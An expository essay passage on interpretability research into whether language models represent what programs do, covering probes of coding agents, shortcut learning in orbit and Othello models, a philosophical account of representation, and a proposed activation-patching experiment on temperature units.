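Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied the models closest to those behind the C compiler of any in this research. They recorded the internal activity of two open models working as agents on real projects, in 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. They then trained linear probes on these recordings to predict whether the current version of the code would pass the benchmark's tests. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen passing version a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes could also predict the test results of code the agent would write about 25 steps later, but with an AUC of only around 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other.

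A probe can score well on such a test just by recognising easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent's programs pass 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. A probe that ignored the programs and only distinguished easy tasks from hard ones would have an AUC of 0.90. It would be useless for choosing between two programs written for the same task.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that this happens to a large extent. They tried several ways of predicting correctness in two open models and tested each on a programming language it hadn't been trained on. The AUC was between 0.67 and 0.81 across all programs, but fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 among programs for the same problem. This effect could explain part of what Silva and colleagues found, especially the predictions about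 code the agent had yet to write. Agents also run tests as they work, so a probe might partly be detecting the test results.

Campos and colleagues also showed that part of a model's activity can control its answer without tracking whether the answer is right. They asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, whether programs were correct, and found a small part of its activity that carried its verdict. In some layers, copying this part from one run to another produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But when the programs were in a different language, using the same part to predict whether the verdict was right worked little better than guessing. So an intervention can identify what causes a model's judgement without showing whether the judgement is based on what the program does.

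### Accurate predictions from narrow rules

*Thinking Machines* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that models only appear to keep track of a running program, because they exploit statistical patterns in code, and that this appearance breaks down when the code departs from familiar templates.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that a network can predict accurately without a general model of its subject. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The best match was a different, nonsensical formula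 in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

The test was a little unfair. The network received only positions, and an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because gravity pulls a heavier planet harder but the planet is also harder to accelerate. The comparison system that recovered Newton's law was given the masses. But a network that had learned how gravity works should at least have found that the force weakens with the square of the distance.

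Othello avoids this difficulty because the moves completely determine the board. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board. When the models made mistakes, the board they produced often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently kept track of enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required. This is compatible with the intervention that changed a square, since a model can use a partial board.

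The equivalent in programming would be a model that represents only as much of a program's behaviour as it needs to write code that passes the usual tests. It might write `largest` correctly for positive numbers without representing any difference between the faulty version and the repaired one. Training on harder tests would lead it to represent more.

A model can also combine narrow rules with a general method. Partway through training, Wu and colleagues' model got 56% of its answers right, largely by giving the number on the first or second line of the program, which was often correct. It later learned to follow the variables, but it kept the old shortcuts and overrode them only when necessary. Finding a shortcut inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general method.

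### When rules amount to a representation

Yetman offers a definition that helps to sort these cases. On his account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

- It carries information about that thing.
- The system can use the information.
- Using it enables the system to behave reliably, despite small changes in circumstances, in ways that concern that thing.
- The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

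Yetman holds that these conditions are together sufficient, but leaves open whether each is necessary. The Othello model appears to meet all four. Jin and Rinard's model probably meets the first three, but they didn't test the fourth. Part of gpt-oss-20b controlled its verdicts, but in some layers that part carried little information about whether the verdicts were right.

Whether a collection of narrow rules meets the third condition depends on how much circumstances vary. Maha's habit of turning right works from any starting point in a town without roadworks, but fails as soon as one turning is blocked. Yetman argues that how much variation a system must cope with depends on which behaviour one wants to explain. A rule that starts `best` at 0 may help explain why a model's shop software works, but it can't explain success at programming in general.

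Yetman also argues that models which retrieve answers by rough similarity still use representations. He imagines a translator that has never seen "kitty" but gives the French for "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters. The translator must represent those pairs to compare them. This seems right, but the conclusion is less interesting than it sounds. A model could represent a great deal about how code looks and very little about what it does, so it is more useful to ask what a model represents than whether it represents anything.

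### From small models to large programs

The small experiments show that training on text can produce internal states that track what a program does. They provide much less evidence about what Claude represents when it writes a compiler. Jin and Rinard's training programs had at most 10 instructions, and a few facts were enough to describe the robot's situation. A compiler has thousands of variables, and an agent can run it instead of keeping track of them. Claude might represent the purpose of each part and very little of what happens at each step. Silva and colleagues expect to find similar representations in the leading models, but say that researchers have yet to demonstrate this.

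The methods themselves can work on large models. Yetman describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to claim that it was the bridge. A comparable test for programming could use the weather service's code:

1. Call the temperature field `temp`, so that only a comment in the first file gives the unit.
2. Prepare a second version that differs only in the comment, which gives the unit as sevenths of a degree. Hardly any existing code would divide a temperature by 7.
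3. Record the model's activity as it reads each version, and find the part that carries the unit.
4. Let the model continue working on the version in tenths, but replace that part of its activity with the recording from the other version.
5. Ask for many new functions. Some should depend on the unit, such as an average temperature or a frost warning, and some should not, such as a count of broken sensors.

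If the model has a general representation of the unit, every function that depends on it should switch to sevenths and the others should work as before. If it relies on separate narrow rules, the average might switch while the frost warning stays in tenths. Replacing random parts of the model's activity should not produce the same switch.

If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stored the unit in two places. Yetman compares this problem to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once, though either would have been enough. The researchers would have to replace both copies of the unit before concluding that the model didn't use the information. They would also need access to the model's internal activity, which for a commercial model like Claude usually means working for the developer or with its permission.
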